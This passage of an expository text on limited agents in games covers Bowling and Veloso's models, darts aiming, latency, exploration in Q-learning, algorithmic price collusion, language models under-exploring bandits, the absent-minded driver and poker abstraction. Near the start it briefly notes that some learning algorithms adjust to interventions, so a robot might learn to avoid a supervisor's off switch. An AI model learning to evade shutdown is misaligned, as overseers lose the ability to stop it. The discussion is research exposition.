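This model also covers any single-agent limitation that τ describes, with $P_A$ as the policy that an observer of the explicit game sees. The reverse is not true, because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, while τ depends only on the state and the chosen action. Suppose a policy goes north with probability 0.5, goes east with probability 0.3 and stays put with probability 0.2, and a safety system forbids going north. An emergency stop turns every order to go north into standing still, so the robot goes east 30% of the time and stays put 70% of the time. Another system might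 delete the forbidden action and scale up the others in proportion, so the robot goes east 60% of the time and stays put 40% of the time. No fixed τ can describe this second system for every policy, because what happens to an order to go north depends on how likely the policy was to choose each of the other actions.

Langlois and Everitt show that some common learning algorithms learn to act as if modifications such as the emergency stop did not exist, while others adjust to them. In the loose-ball example, the first kind would keep taking the direct route and the second would learn to go around. Neither tendency is always better. A designer would want a robot to allow for damage to its own motors, but might not want it to learn how to avoid a supervisor's off switch.

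### How poor control moves the best target

A robot with poor control can attempt every action, but the result varies. Bowling and Veloso list badly tuned servos (motors that hold a position), poor wheel grip and system delays as causes. The best target can depend on the player's accuracy, so an inaccurate player may do better by aiming at a different target from an accurate one.

Darts is a good illustration. The highest-scoring spot on the board is the triple 20, a narrow strip worth 60 points. The sectors on either side of the 20 are worth only 1 and 5, whereas the neighbours of the 19 are worth 3 and 7. Ignore the triples for a moment, and suppose that a dart lands in each of the two neighbouring sectors with probability $q$ and otherwise in the sector the player aimed at. The average scores are

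$$\text{aiming at 20: } 20(1-2q)+(1+5)q=20-34q,$$

$$\text{aiming at 19: } 19(1-2q)+(3+7)q=19-28q.$$

The two averages are equal at $q=1/6$, when the player misses a third of the time. A player who misses less often should aim at the 20, and one who misses more often should aim at the 19. With $q=0.2$, for instance, the average is 13.2 when aiming at the 20 and 13.4 when aiming at the 19.

Tibshirani, Price and Taylor (2011), in *A statistician plays darts*, carried out the analysis for the full board. They treated the landing point as the point of aim plus a random error, which follows a bell curve in each direction. If $s(x)$ is the score at point $x$ and $p_\sigma$ describes errors with standard deviation σ, the average score from aiming at $\mu$ is

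$$\int s(x)\,p_\sigma(x-\mu)\,dx.$$

The best aiming point $\mu$ for a very accurate player is in the triple 20. It jumps across the board to the triple 19 when the standard deviation σ of the player's throws reaches between 16 and 17 millimetres. As σ grows further, the best aiming point curves in towards the middle, and at 100 millimetres it is a little below and to the left of the bullseye. A player's σ can be estimated from a record of scores.

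The jump means that two players of almost equal skill may have good reason to aim at opposite ends of the board. An observer who assumed perfect control would conclude that the player aiming at the 19 didn't know the rules. Similarly, the less accurate a soccer robot is, the further inside the post it should aim when shooting at an open goal.

As with a broken motor, the loss depends on whether the player adjusts. At $q=0.3$ in the simplified game, the player averages 9.8 when aiming at the 20 and 10.6 when aiming at the 19, compared with 20 under perfect control. Inaccuracy therefore reduces the average score by 9.4 points even with the better target, and aiming at the 20 reduces it by another 0.8.

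### Acting late

Latency is the delay between an event and the robot's response to it. The camera has to capture an image, the computer has to find the robots and the ball and choose an action, and the command has to reach the motors. The situation has changed by the time the wheels turn.

In Bowling's robot soccer league, such delays often use up half the time a team has to respond to a hard shot from midfield. When they do, the ball rolls 67 centimetres before the goalkeeper starts to move. If we ignore the time needed to accelerate, a goalkeeper that moves sideways at two metres per second could cover 56 centimetres in the 0.28 seconds the shot takes, but only 29 centimetres in the time left.

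A team can partly make up for latency by predicting where everything will be when an order takes effect. This works well for a ball rolling in a straight line. It works less well for an opponent, which can change direction after the robot has committed to a move, and worst for an opponent that chooses its moves at random.

Latency is also hard to fit into Bowling and Veloso's two models. Suppose every order in grid soccer takes effect one turn late. The robot may act differently on two visits to the same state, because it gave the orders in different earlier states. No restricted policy space includes this behaviour, since a policy gives the probability of each action based only on the current state. The mapping τ doesn't describe it either, since τ depends on the current choice and not on the previous one.

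The standard remedy is to include the pending order in the state. With five possible orders, the one-attacker game grows from 380 states to 1,900 if the delay is one turn, or 9,500 if it is two. The new game can represent the delay exactly, but it has more states than the original, so it can't be an implicit game.

### Mistakes as a tool of game theory

Game theorists studied players whose actions go wrong long before robot soccer. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Reinhard Selten (1975) imagined that every player has a small chance of choosing any action by mistake, an idea now known as the "trembling hand". He used it to rule out equilibria that make sense only if nobody makes mistakes.

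Suppose two robots on a team can each press forward or hold back. Both earn 1 if they both press, and 0 otherwise. Both pressing is an equilibrium. So is both holding back, because a robot that presses alone still earns 0. But if a robot that means to hold back presses by mistake 1% of the time, its teammate earns more by trying to press than by trying to hold back. This remains true however small the chance of a mistake, as long as it isn't zero, so Selten's test keeps the equilibrium in which both press and rejects the other.

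Selten's theory uses hypothetical mistakes, whose probability shrinks towards zero, to help select among equilibria. A robot's real mistakes may stay frequent, and they can then change which choice is best, as they do in darts. Selten also assumed that mistakes at different moments are independent, but a worn wheel may pull a robot the same way every time. This is easier to correct, because the robot can steer slightly the other way.

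### Why the tables disagree about poor control

Poor control has two ticks in Bowling and Veloso's 2002 report, one in Bowling's thesis and two in the 2004 article. None of these works explains why the number changed. The 2002 report described implicit games only informally, as other games that a limited agent plays optimally. The thesis added the mapping τ and a stricter condition that the result of any choice in the implicit game must be equivalent to some mixture of actions available in the explicit game. Only some kinds of poor control meet this condition.

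Suppose a robot in grid soccer, when ordered to go north, goes north 80% of the time, east 10% and west 10%. All three moves are ordinary actions, so τ can describe the fault with these probabilities. The restricted policy space consists of all the policies the robot can produce with such orders. This kind of poor control deserves both ticks.

Suppose the robot's wheels slip and it sometimes lands on the square diagonally to the north-east. None of its five actions leads there. An equal mixture of north and east would put it on the northern square half the time and the eastern square the other half, but never on the diagonal one. No τ can describe this slip, which is a good reason to withhold the tick for implicit games.

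The same slip also undermines the tick for restricted policies, since every policy in that model consists of probabilities for the original actions. Under the strict definitions, then, slips that amount to ordinary actions seem to earn two ticks and other slips none. A single tick would make sense under the looser wording of 2002, which would allow an implicit game to include the diagonal move while a restricted policy space could not. The single tick may also have been an oversight. The article prints the same definition as the thesis, so a change of definition can't explain why the article went back to two ticks.

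Whether a slip fits the two models can depend on the choice of baseline. Bowling suggests a broad baseline for real robot soccer, under which driving off at an angle would count as an action, even if this particular robot could never do it on purpose. A slip that sends the robot off at that angle is then a mixture of available actions, so it fits both models and both ticks are justified. If the baseline includes only the five actions of grid soccer, the slip fits neither model.

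## What does forced or insufficient exploration do to play?

A robot takes wrong actions by accident when its wheels slip, but while it is learning it also takes some on purpose, because it can't find out how good an action is without trying it.

Suppose a player faces five buttons. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, the other four give a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, and the player doesn't know which is which. The player presses each button once, then always presses the one with the highest average so far. The best button has a 40% chance of giving nothing on its first press, and there is a 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87% chance that at least one of the others gives a reward. If both happen, the best button's average stays at 0 while some other button's average is always higher, so the player never goes back to it. This happens in about 35% of games, and for the rest of the game the player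 gets 0.2 less per press, on average, than the best button would give.

The simplest remedy is *ε-greedy* play, which means choosing a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. Such a player will eventually identify the best button but will keep pressing the others. With ε = 0.1, a random press earns 0.44 on average, so exploring lowers the average reward by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.44) = 0.016 per press. Never exploring lowers it by at least 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07, over four times as much.

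The best exploration rate depends on how long the game will last and how much the payoffs differ, which the player usually doesn't know. Q-learning does not calculate the best rate. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that the designer has to decide how and how much the program explores.

### A minimum probability for every action

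A fixed exploration rate sets a minimum probability for every action. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with ε = 0.1, each move must have a probability between 1/30 and 28/30. The equilibrium policy gives each move a probability of 1/3, so a player can explore at this rate and still play it exactly. More generally, Bowling and Veloso prove that if limited players can still play a Nash equilibrium, it remains an equilibrium for them. No player could gain by switching policies before the limitation, and the limitation only removes policies to switch to.

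This assumes that the player can also randomise deliberately, which Q-learners can't. If an ε-greedy Q-learner currently favours Rock, an opponent who always plays Paper wins an average of 28 rounds in 30 and loses one, gaining 0.9 a round. The Q-learner can approximate an even mix only by changing which move it favours from time to time, and an opponent who can predict the changes will still beat it.

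Exploration has a direct cost when a single action is best. The average loss per decision is

$$\varepsilon\,(v_{\text{best}}-v_{\text{average}}),$$

where $v_{\text{best}}$ is the value of the best action and $v_{\text{average}}$ is the average over all the actions. Against an opponent who always plays Rock, Paper earns 1 and the three moves average 0, so a player with ε = 0.1 earns 0.9 instead of 1. The loss can be much greater in a task with many steps, because one bad action may undo all the good ones before it.

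### Walking along a cliff

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, illustrates this with a walker on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The walker starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. It loses 1 point for each move, but if it steps onto a cliff square it loses 100 and goes back to the start.

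The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge and down to the goal, in 13 moves. With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, the walker makes any particular wrong move 2.5% of the time. It is one wrong move from the cliff on the starting square and on ten squares along the edge. If we ignore detours, the chance of falling at least once in those 11 steps is

$$1-0.975^{11}\approx 24\%.$$

At that rate, the walker falls about 0.32 times for each time it reaches the goal, so it loses about 32 points from falls on top of the 13 it loses for moves. Walking one row higher takes 15 moves. The walker can still fall from the starting square, but above the cliff it has to make two wrong moves in a row to fall, so the chance of falling drops to about 3%. It then loses about 18 points in total instead of 45.

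Whether a learner finds the safer route depends on how it updates its estimates. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, it receives a reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. Q-learning moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$, the value of that action, towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

which assumes that the best available action will come next. A related method called Sarsa moves it towards

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

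where $a'$ is the action the learner really does take next, including any random one. On an edge square, one action in 40 is a step off the cliff. This makes each edge square look at least 2.5 points worse to Sarsa than to Q-learning, and a detour of two moves soon looks cheap.

In Sutton and Barto's experiment, Q-learning learned the values of the route along the edge and sometimes fell off, while Sarsa learned the longer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning had found the best route for the explicit game, in which the walker doesn't explore, but Sarsa collected more reward during learning because it had solved the implicit game, in which the walker does.

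If exploration stops after training, Q-learning's route is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that Sarsa also finds the best route if exploration fades to zero slowly enough for the learner to keep trying every action. So a designer needs to know whether the agent will still explore once it is in use.

### Mistakes that depend on their cost

An ε-greedy walker is as likely to step off the cliff as to waste a move. Under another common rule, *softmax* or Boltzmann exploration, the chance of choosing an action falls as the action gets worse:

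$$\Pr(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/T}}.$$

In softmax exploration, the temperature $T$ controls how random the walker's moves are. Suppose that $T=1$ and the walker already knows the true values of its moves. On an edge square, going back or up is worth 2 points less than going forward, and stepping off the cliff is worth over 100 points less. The walker then goes back or up about 21% of the time but almost never falls. An ε-greedy walker with ε = 0.1 makes wrong moves only 7.5% of the time, but a third of those moves take it off the cliff. Softmax does not protect the walker from falling early in learning, before it has discovered that the cliff is dangerous.

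Economists use the same formula to describe people who make errors. In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games*, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (1995) assumed that players misjudge the value of each option by a random amount. A small error can reverse the order of two nearly equal options, but only a large one can make a terrible option look best. With $T=1$, a player choosing between two options picks the worse one 48% of the time if it is worth 0.1 less, and 0.7% of the time if it is worth 5 less. An ε-greedy player with ε = 0.1 picks the worse option 5% of the time in both cases.

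In a *quantal response equilibrium*, every player chooses in this noisy way, and each move's value reflects the noise in the other players' choices. As the temperature falls towards zero, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the even mix is a quantal response equilibrium at any temperature, because all three moves have the same value against an even mix.

### Learners that never settle

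Unlike a cliff, other learners change their behaviour. Each player's exploration also makes the game noisier for the others, so a player can explore more than is good for the group even if exploring does not reduce its own reward.

In *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010) analysed two ε-greedy Q-learners repeatedly playing a two-action game with no memory of earlier rounds. They made the learning steps infinitely small, which turned the random process into a set of equations. The learners always settled on an equilibrium in games such as Matching Pennies and Bach or Stravinsky, but could fail to settle when some outcome gave both players a higher payoff than a Nash equilibrium did.

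The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game of this kind. In Wunder and colleagues' version, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. From some starting estimates, however, the learners kept moving chaotically between cooperation and defection. With ε = 0.1, they averaged about 2.75 and 2.45, compared with 1 for a method that converged to the equilibrium.

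Cooperation lasts because the learners seldom try defecting. Suppose both favour cooperating, and one estimates that defecting is worth 1. Against a partner who cooperates 95% of the time, defecting is actually worth 3.85 and cooperating 2.85. But the learner defects on only 5% of its turns, so its estimate rises slowly. If the learner cares only about immediate rewards, as in the experiment, Wunder and colleagues' equations imply that the estimate takes about 21 units of time to overtake the value of cooperating. With ε = 0.01, it takes about 219 units. Once defection looks better, the learner switches, its partner's rewards fall, and the partner eventually defects too.

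Less exploration therefore meant longer spells of cooperation, and both players could earn more by failing to respond well to each other. But a newcomer who defected would take advantage of both, so the higher earnings don't make either player's policy good.

The sudden change of favourite matters here. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) reports that softmax learners, whose probabilities change smoothly, always settle in two-action games if they keep exploring, and end up playing both actions some of the time. If they explore enough, they settle at the same point wherever they start.

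Remembering the previous round gives ε-greedy learners more ways to cooperate. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) had two learners with this memory play the Prisoner's Dilemma and never let exploration fade. A learner's strategy is its preferred action after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, so there are 16 strategies and 256 pairs of strategies. The learners kept moving from pair to pair, and Meylahn and Schäfer measured how much time they spent in each.

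Under some settings, the learners spent more time in cooperative pairs than in mutual defection. The main cooperative strategy was "win-stay, lose-shift", which answers a partner's defection with defection but can return to cooperation. Meylahn and Schäfer reasoned that a pair of strategies should last longer if the best action is well ahead of the alternative, because random fluctuations are less likely to reverse their ranking. A formula based on the gap between the two actions predicted well which settings would favour cooperation.

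### Did the pricing programs explore too little?

Learners that cooperate when they should compete are a practical concern if they set prices. Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms whose Q-learning programs repeatedly chose among 15 prices. Each program remembered both firms' last prices, so it had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 values to estimate. The programs began by choosing at random and explored less and less over time, with

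$$\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t}.$$

A larger β makes exploration fade faster. The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0%, the profit under ordinary competition, to 100%, the profit if the firms acted as a single monopoly. Average profits were between 70% and 90% across all the learning and exploration rates they tried. If one program cut its price, the other responded with a temporary price war, after which both gradually returned to high prices. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate.

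Such punishments can make high prices a rational choice, because a firm that undercuts its rival loses more later than it gains. Calvano and colleagues checked whether each program's final strategy was a best response to the other's. When random exploration alone tried each of the 3,375 combinations about 20 times, both programs were best-responding in about half of the runs, and on average they fell only 0.2% short of the achievable payoff. Best responses were less common when exploration faded faster. Programs with no memory, which can't punish undercutting, earned little more than competitive profits.

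Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated programs that bought and sold a storable good, with battery operators as their example, and again found outcomes that looked like collusion. They suggested a less sophisticated explanation, that imperfect exploration could produce these outcomes because programs that haven't tried enough alternatives may never learn that competing pays better.

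*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) works out this mechanism for Q-learners without memory in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If exploration fades too quickly, learners that overrate cooperation don't try defecting often enough to correct the mistake. If exploration stays constant, they don't settle on cooperation. This is consistent with Wunder and colleagues' result, in which learners kept returning to cooperation but never settled on it.

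Abada and colleagues also simulated a market in which firms choose how much to produce. These programs did remember the previous period, and their exploration rates fell to 0.1%, 1% or 10% by the end of training. More thorough exploration led to less cooperation. More advanced learning methods cooperated less than Q-learning and earned more when competing against it. A firm would therefore have little reason to choose Q-learning unless it expected its rivals to choose it too.

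In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied to work by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes that the kind of exploration matters as well as the amount. The programs in that work charged high prices even without memory, but they did not explore at random. They began with profit estimates that were far too high, so each price they tried earned less than estimated and they moved on to another. Once the estimates matched the profits they were getting, nothing prompted them to try the other prices again.

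Calvano and colleagues compared both kinds of exploration in a market where each unit cost 1 to supply and a monopoly would charge 2. Without memory, programs that started with high estimates settled on prices well above cost, while those that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. When the random explorers had memory and put enough weight on future profits, they earned over 80% of monopoly profits and punished price cuts.

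This shows that random exploration does not raise prices by itself. It doesn't fully answer Abada and colleagues, whose programs had memory and still cooperated less when they explored more. In Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiment, by contrast, profits tended to be highest when exploration faded slowly, although they eventually fell if it faded too slowly. The two experiments used different markets, and exploration always died out in Calvano and colleagues' experiment but could stay as high as 10% in Abada and colleagues'.

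Researchers also disagree about whether the punishments keep prices high. In *Less than meets the eye* (2024), Lambin argues that the punishments and the high prices both come from programs experimenting at the same time and revising their estimates slowly, and that neither causes the other. If so, the price wars that Calvano and colleagues observed are not good evidence of collusion. Meylahn and Schäfer's results weaken a different part of the sceptics' case, because their learners often cooperated even though their exploration never decreased.

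Collusion between pricing programs also depends on when they update their prices. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let two programs update at random moments and varied how often they did so together. Programs without memory stopped colluding when they rarely updated together. Programs given the rival's current price colluded at almost any timing, while those given only its average price since their own last update colluded only when their updates were closely synchronised. The researchers conclude that fears of collusion may be exaggerated for markets where firms update independently and can't easily see each other's prices.

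Most of these experiments judge the programs by their final behaviour, so losses during exploration don't count. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) calls exploration a "costless pre-game". A real firm would lose money on every bad price it tried. In the middle of the range Calvano and colleagues tested, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, so a firm learning in a live market would have good reason to cut exploration short.

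### Stopping the search too soon

Too little exploration is a different limitation from forced exploration. A player stuck on a poor button can press the best one, so its restricted policy space may still contain the best policy, but it never learns to use that policy. Bowling and Veloso's definition of a limitation includes such failures to learn, but their models of exploration cover only forced random actions. No fixed list of missing policies could describe the stuck player, because the button it settles on depends on luck in its first few presses.

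Language models can make the same mistake when they act as agents. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on games like the one with five buttons, which are called *bandit problems* after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The models were not trained for the task and learned only from the record of earlier rounds in their prompts. In the harder version, one button paid with probability 0.6 and four paid with probability 0.4, as in the example above, and the game lasted 100 rounds.

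Only one arrangement led to satisfactory exploration. It asked GPT-4 to reason step by step and replaced the raw record with a summary of how often each button had been tried and how often it had given a reward. In many of the other runs, the model settled on a button early and never returned to the best one. Some models instead spread their choices almost evenly and did not use the results they had seen.

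In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models. The models tended to commit early to the best option they had seen, and the smaller ones also copied whichever action appeared most often in the record. Sometimes a model correctly explained how to solve the problem and then chose a different action. Training the models with reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning made them explore more and choose better. All these models are now old, so the experiments are better evidence of how a language model can under-explore than of how often current ones do.

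## What happens when an agent merges situations or follows ready-made sub-plans?

More exploration can't help an agent that has to treat two different situations as one. It may learn how well each action works on average across the two and still choose badly in both.

Bowling and Veloso class state aliasing as physical and state abstraction as rational, but both restrict an agent without memory in the same way. Whether a camera or a designer merges states $s$ and $s'$,

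$$\pi(s,a)=\pi(s',a)\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The practical difference is that a designer can choose to merge states in which the same action works well, whereas a camera merges any states that look alike.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver planning a late-night trip home from a bar. The second exit from the highway leads home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and a driver who passes both exits spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one.

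A driver with a working memory earns 4. The absent-minded driver needs one rule for both intersections. Always leaving earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. Suppose instead that the driver continues with probability $p$ each time. The chance of getting home is then $p(1-p)$ and the chance of ending up at the motel is $p^2$, so the average payoff is

$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2.$$

Tossing a coin at each intersection ($p=1/2$) earns 1.25. The best choice is $p=2/3$, which earns 4/3.

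Randomising helps the driver, even with no opponent to outguess, because the driver needs to do different things at the two intersections and only chance can make that happen. The soccer robot that couldn't see which side of the goal the defender was covering gained nothing from randomising. It met only one of its two merged states in each attempt, so its value was linear in the probability of shooting right and was highest when that probability was 0 or 1. The driver can meet both merged states on one trip, which puts $p^2$ into the formula. Piccione and Rubinstein, who credit the result to a 1957 paper by Isbell, prove that a lone decision maker can gain from randomising only if a single run can pass through the same merged situation more than once.

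The driver also has to randomise separately at each exit. A driver who tosses a coin in the bar and follows the result all the way gets 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Bowling and Veloso's players make a fresh random choice at every step, so they can achieve the 4/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein call the example a paradox because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon the plan. When a driver who always continues reaches an intersection, it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now would earn ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 on average, more than the 1 from following the plan, even though the driver has learned nothing new. The same problem arises under the plan with $p=2/3$, where the driver is at the first intersection with probability 0.6 and switching to $p=1/3$ from there on appears to raise the average payoff from 1.6 to 1.8.

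In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but that there is no inconsistency. The calculation supports this if the driver can change only the present decision and expects to follow the plan at the other intersection. Continuing (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) and leaving (0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4) then both earn 1.6, so the driver gains nothing by departing from the plan. The dispute matters less for a robot whose designer fixes the policy in advance, because the designer is always in the position of the driver in the bar.

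An agent can end up in the driver's position without forgetting anything. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that someone may remember every intersection and still fail to work out that this is the seventeenth. They also mention Isbell's interpretation, in which the decision maker is an organisation that gives many agents the same instructions, perhaps to keep the instructions simple. Similarly, a designer who merges states to keep a policy small gives the agent the same instructions in each of those states.

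### What memory restores

The driver can raise the payoff from 4/3 to 4 by remembering only whether an exit has gone by. Singh and colleagues give an example in which a little memory helps even more. An agent moves between two states that look the same. In one state, action B gives a reward of $R$ and takes the agent to the other state, while action A gives $-R$ and leaves it where it is. In the other state, A and B swap roles. The table shows the values for $R=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9.

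| Policy | Rewards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state and picks the right action | 1 every turn | 10 |
| Alternates between A and B | At worst −1 once, then 1 every turn | 8 |
| Tosses a coin every turn | 0 on average | 0 |
| Always takes the same action | At best 1 once, then −1 every turn | −8 |

To alternate, the agent must remember its last action. Without any memory, the best it can do is toss a coin. Singh and colleagues conclude that merging just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss, since $R$ can be any size. That is true of the absolute loss, but a larger $R$ also widens the gap between the best and worst possible results, so tossing a coin always leaves the agent halfway between them.

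Memory helps only if something in the past distinguishes the merged states. The robot shooting at a half-covered goal could remember everything it had seen and still not know where the defender was, so it would need a better camera.

Merging also makes learning less reliable. A Q-learner's estimate for a merged state is an average over the real states behind it, weighted by how often the learner visits each. Singh and colleagues show that the estimates therefore depend on how the learner explores, which is not true of Q-learning when the agent can see the full state. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The paper adds that memoryless policies often do fairly well in practice.

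A designer who has a simulator can also train an expert that sees the full state and have the limited agent imitate it. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in tasks where the hidden state changes without randomness. When the expert advised the agent on situations the agent itself had reached, the imitating agent performed best in every task and learned faster.

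An imitator may lack information that the expert uses. An expert driver continues at the first intersection and leaves at the second. An absent-minded driver who copied those proportions would continue half the time and earn 1.25 on average, less than the 4/3 he could average by taking his bad memory into account.

### When merging costs little

Merging states is harmless if they are alike. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) describes a grid 10 squares high and 4 wide in which the agent earns a reward for reaching the top. The four squares in each row are equally far from the reward, so the designer can treat each row as one state, reducing 40 states to 10 without lowering the reward the agent can earn.

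In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman gave a general condition under which an agent loses nothing when its designer merges states. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing optimally afterwards. The condition is that each action has the same $Q^*$ in all the merged states.

Exact matches are rare outside toy problems, so Abel and colleagues allowed a difference of up to ε (a tolerance here, not an exploration rate). They assumed a single agent and rewards between 0 and 1, and required

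$$|Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s',a)|\le\varepsilon$$

for every action $a$ and every pair of merged states. If the agent solves the smaller problem and applies the solution to the original one, its loss from any starting state is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Merging situations can shift each action's value by up to ε, and these shifts accumulate over later moves to at most ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate a poor action by that much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so it can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value on a single choice. It can repeat the mistake on every move, so the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

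This guarantee weakens quickly as the tolerance ε grows. With γ = 0.95, the most an agent can earn is 20 and the bound is 800ε. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows a loss of 8, and a tolerance of 0.025 or more allows the agent to lose everything. Checking the condition also requires $Q^*$, which the designer would normally know only after solving the full problem. Abel and colleagues prove a second bound for merging states with similar rewards and transitions. That condition is easier to check, but the bound grows with the number of states.

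In practice, the loss can be much smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues solved several small problems exactly, merged as many states as a given ε allowed and measured the resulting performance. In a problem where a taxi picks up and delivers passengers, merging did not reduce performance until ε reached about 0.025, after which performance fell sharply. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, performance declined gradually. Abel and colleagues explain that the taxi receives no reward unless it completes its task, so losing one crucial distinction between states can make it fail entirely, while the random problem has many policies that are nearly as good as the best.

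The absent-minded driver's intersections are far from meeting the condition. Leaving the highway is worth 0 at one and 4 at the other.

### Why a finer abstraction can play worse poker

If a designer splits a merged state in two, a single agent's best available policy can't get worse, because the agent can still act the same way in both halves. Poker programmers once reasoned similarly. Two-player limit Texas Hold'em has about 10¹⁸ states, so they merged similar hands, found an equilibrium of the smaller game and used it in the real one. As computers improved, they merged less and expected stronger play.

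Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues tested this expectation in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (2009), using Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card, and a shared card appears after a round of betting. A player who pairs the shared card wins; otherwise, the higher private card wins. The game is small enough to calculate a strategy's *exploitability*, which is how much an opponent who knows the strategy can gain from its departure from equilibrium.

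In the merged versions below, players know whether the shared card matches their own, but if it doesn't, they don't know its rank. The versions differ in how much players know about their private card. Exploitability is measured in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

| What both players can distinguish | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| No private cards | 755.8 |
| Jack from the other two | 440.6 |
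| Jack, queen and king | 359.9 |
| King from the other two | 272.2 |
| Everything in the full game | 0 |

Letting players distinguish jacks from queens, when they could already recognise kings, made the strategy about a third more exploitable. Adding bet sizes could also make a strategy more exploitable. In a no-limit version, a strategy from a game where the only bet allowed was all of a player's chips had an exploitability of 238.0. Adding a bet equal to the pot raised it to 373.3, but adding half-pot and double-pot bets as well reduced it to 94.0.

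A game can have several equilibria, and the solver might have found a bad one. To check, Waugh and colleagues also found the least exploitable equilibrium for each card abstraction. The finer abstraction's equilibrium was still more exploitable, at 357.7 against 272.2.

They explain the effect with a small game. The table shows the row player's payoffs, which the column player wants to keep low.

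| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player should choose B with probability 8/9, which guarantees an average of about 5.33. If the abstraction gives the column player only a and b, the row player can guarantee 7 by choosing B with any probability of at least 5/8. Even the worst of those probabilities guarantees 3.75 in the full game.

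Adding c makes the smaller game more realistic, but the row player gets only 5 when it plays B against c, so it reduces the probability of B to 6/11. Because the smaller game still lacks d, the row player has no reason to avoid A. In the full game, the opponent can respond to the increased use of A by playing d, and the row player's guarantee falls to about 3.27.

Giving the row player more choices in the abstraction can also leave it worse off in the full game. If the abstraction allows the row player only B and the column player only c, the row player chooses B, which guarantees 5 in the full game. If the abstraction also allows A, the row player switches to exploit the column player's restriction to c, against which A earns 8. But in the full game the column player can also choose d, against which A earns 0.

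Waugh and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the opponent plays the full game and only the player's own side uses an abstraction. In Leduc Hold'em, exploitability then fell from 219.3 for a player who couldn't distinguish any private cards to 55.2 for one who could distinguish all three. But a game with even one unabstracted player is usually too large to solve.

Exploitability measures the worst case, but real opponents seldom know a program's whole strategy. In the annual computer poker competitions up to then, the winner each year was, roughly speaking, the program that had solved the largest abstract game. Finer abstractions may therefore have helped against actual opponents, even if they gave no guarantee.

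Later work looked for better ways to use a limited amount of detail. *Strategy Grafting in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Bard and Bowling) starts with a strategy for the whole game and attaches more detailed pieces that are solved separately. Another approach makes players forget earlier details, such as how strong their hand was before the latest card, so that the program can make finer distinctions about the present. This had become the leading method in practice by 2014, when Kroer and Sandholm gave general guarantees for it in *Extensive-Form Game Imperfect-Recall Abstractions With Bounds*.

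A designer has to leave out some bets to make the game solvable, but can't tell which ones matter until it is solved. Brown and Sandholm's *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* combines the two steps, so the program can add bets while solving the game. Their program Libratus, which beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em in 2017, used a coarse strategy for the early betting and worked out a finer one during each hand. It could then respond to the opponent's actual bet instead of rounding it to the nearest bet in the abstraction.

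### Ready-made routines and reused solutions

Designers can also shorten a task by grouping actions over time. In the late 1990s, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh developed a standard way to do this, using *options*. An option has a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs and a rule for stopping. A soccer robot might have an option for dribbling to the halfway line. An ordinary, or *primitive*, action is an option that stops after one step.

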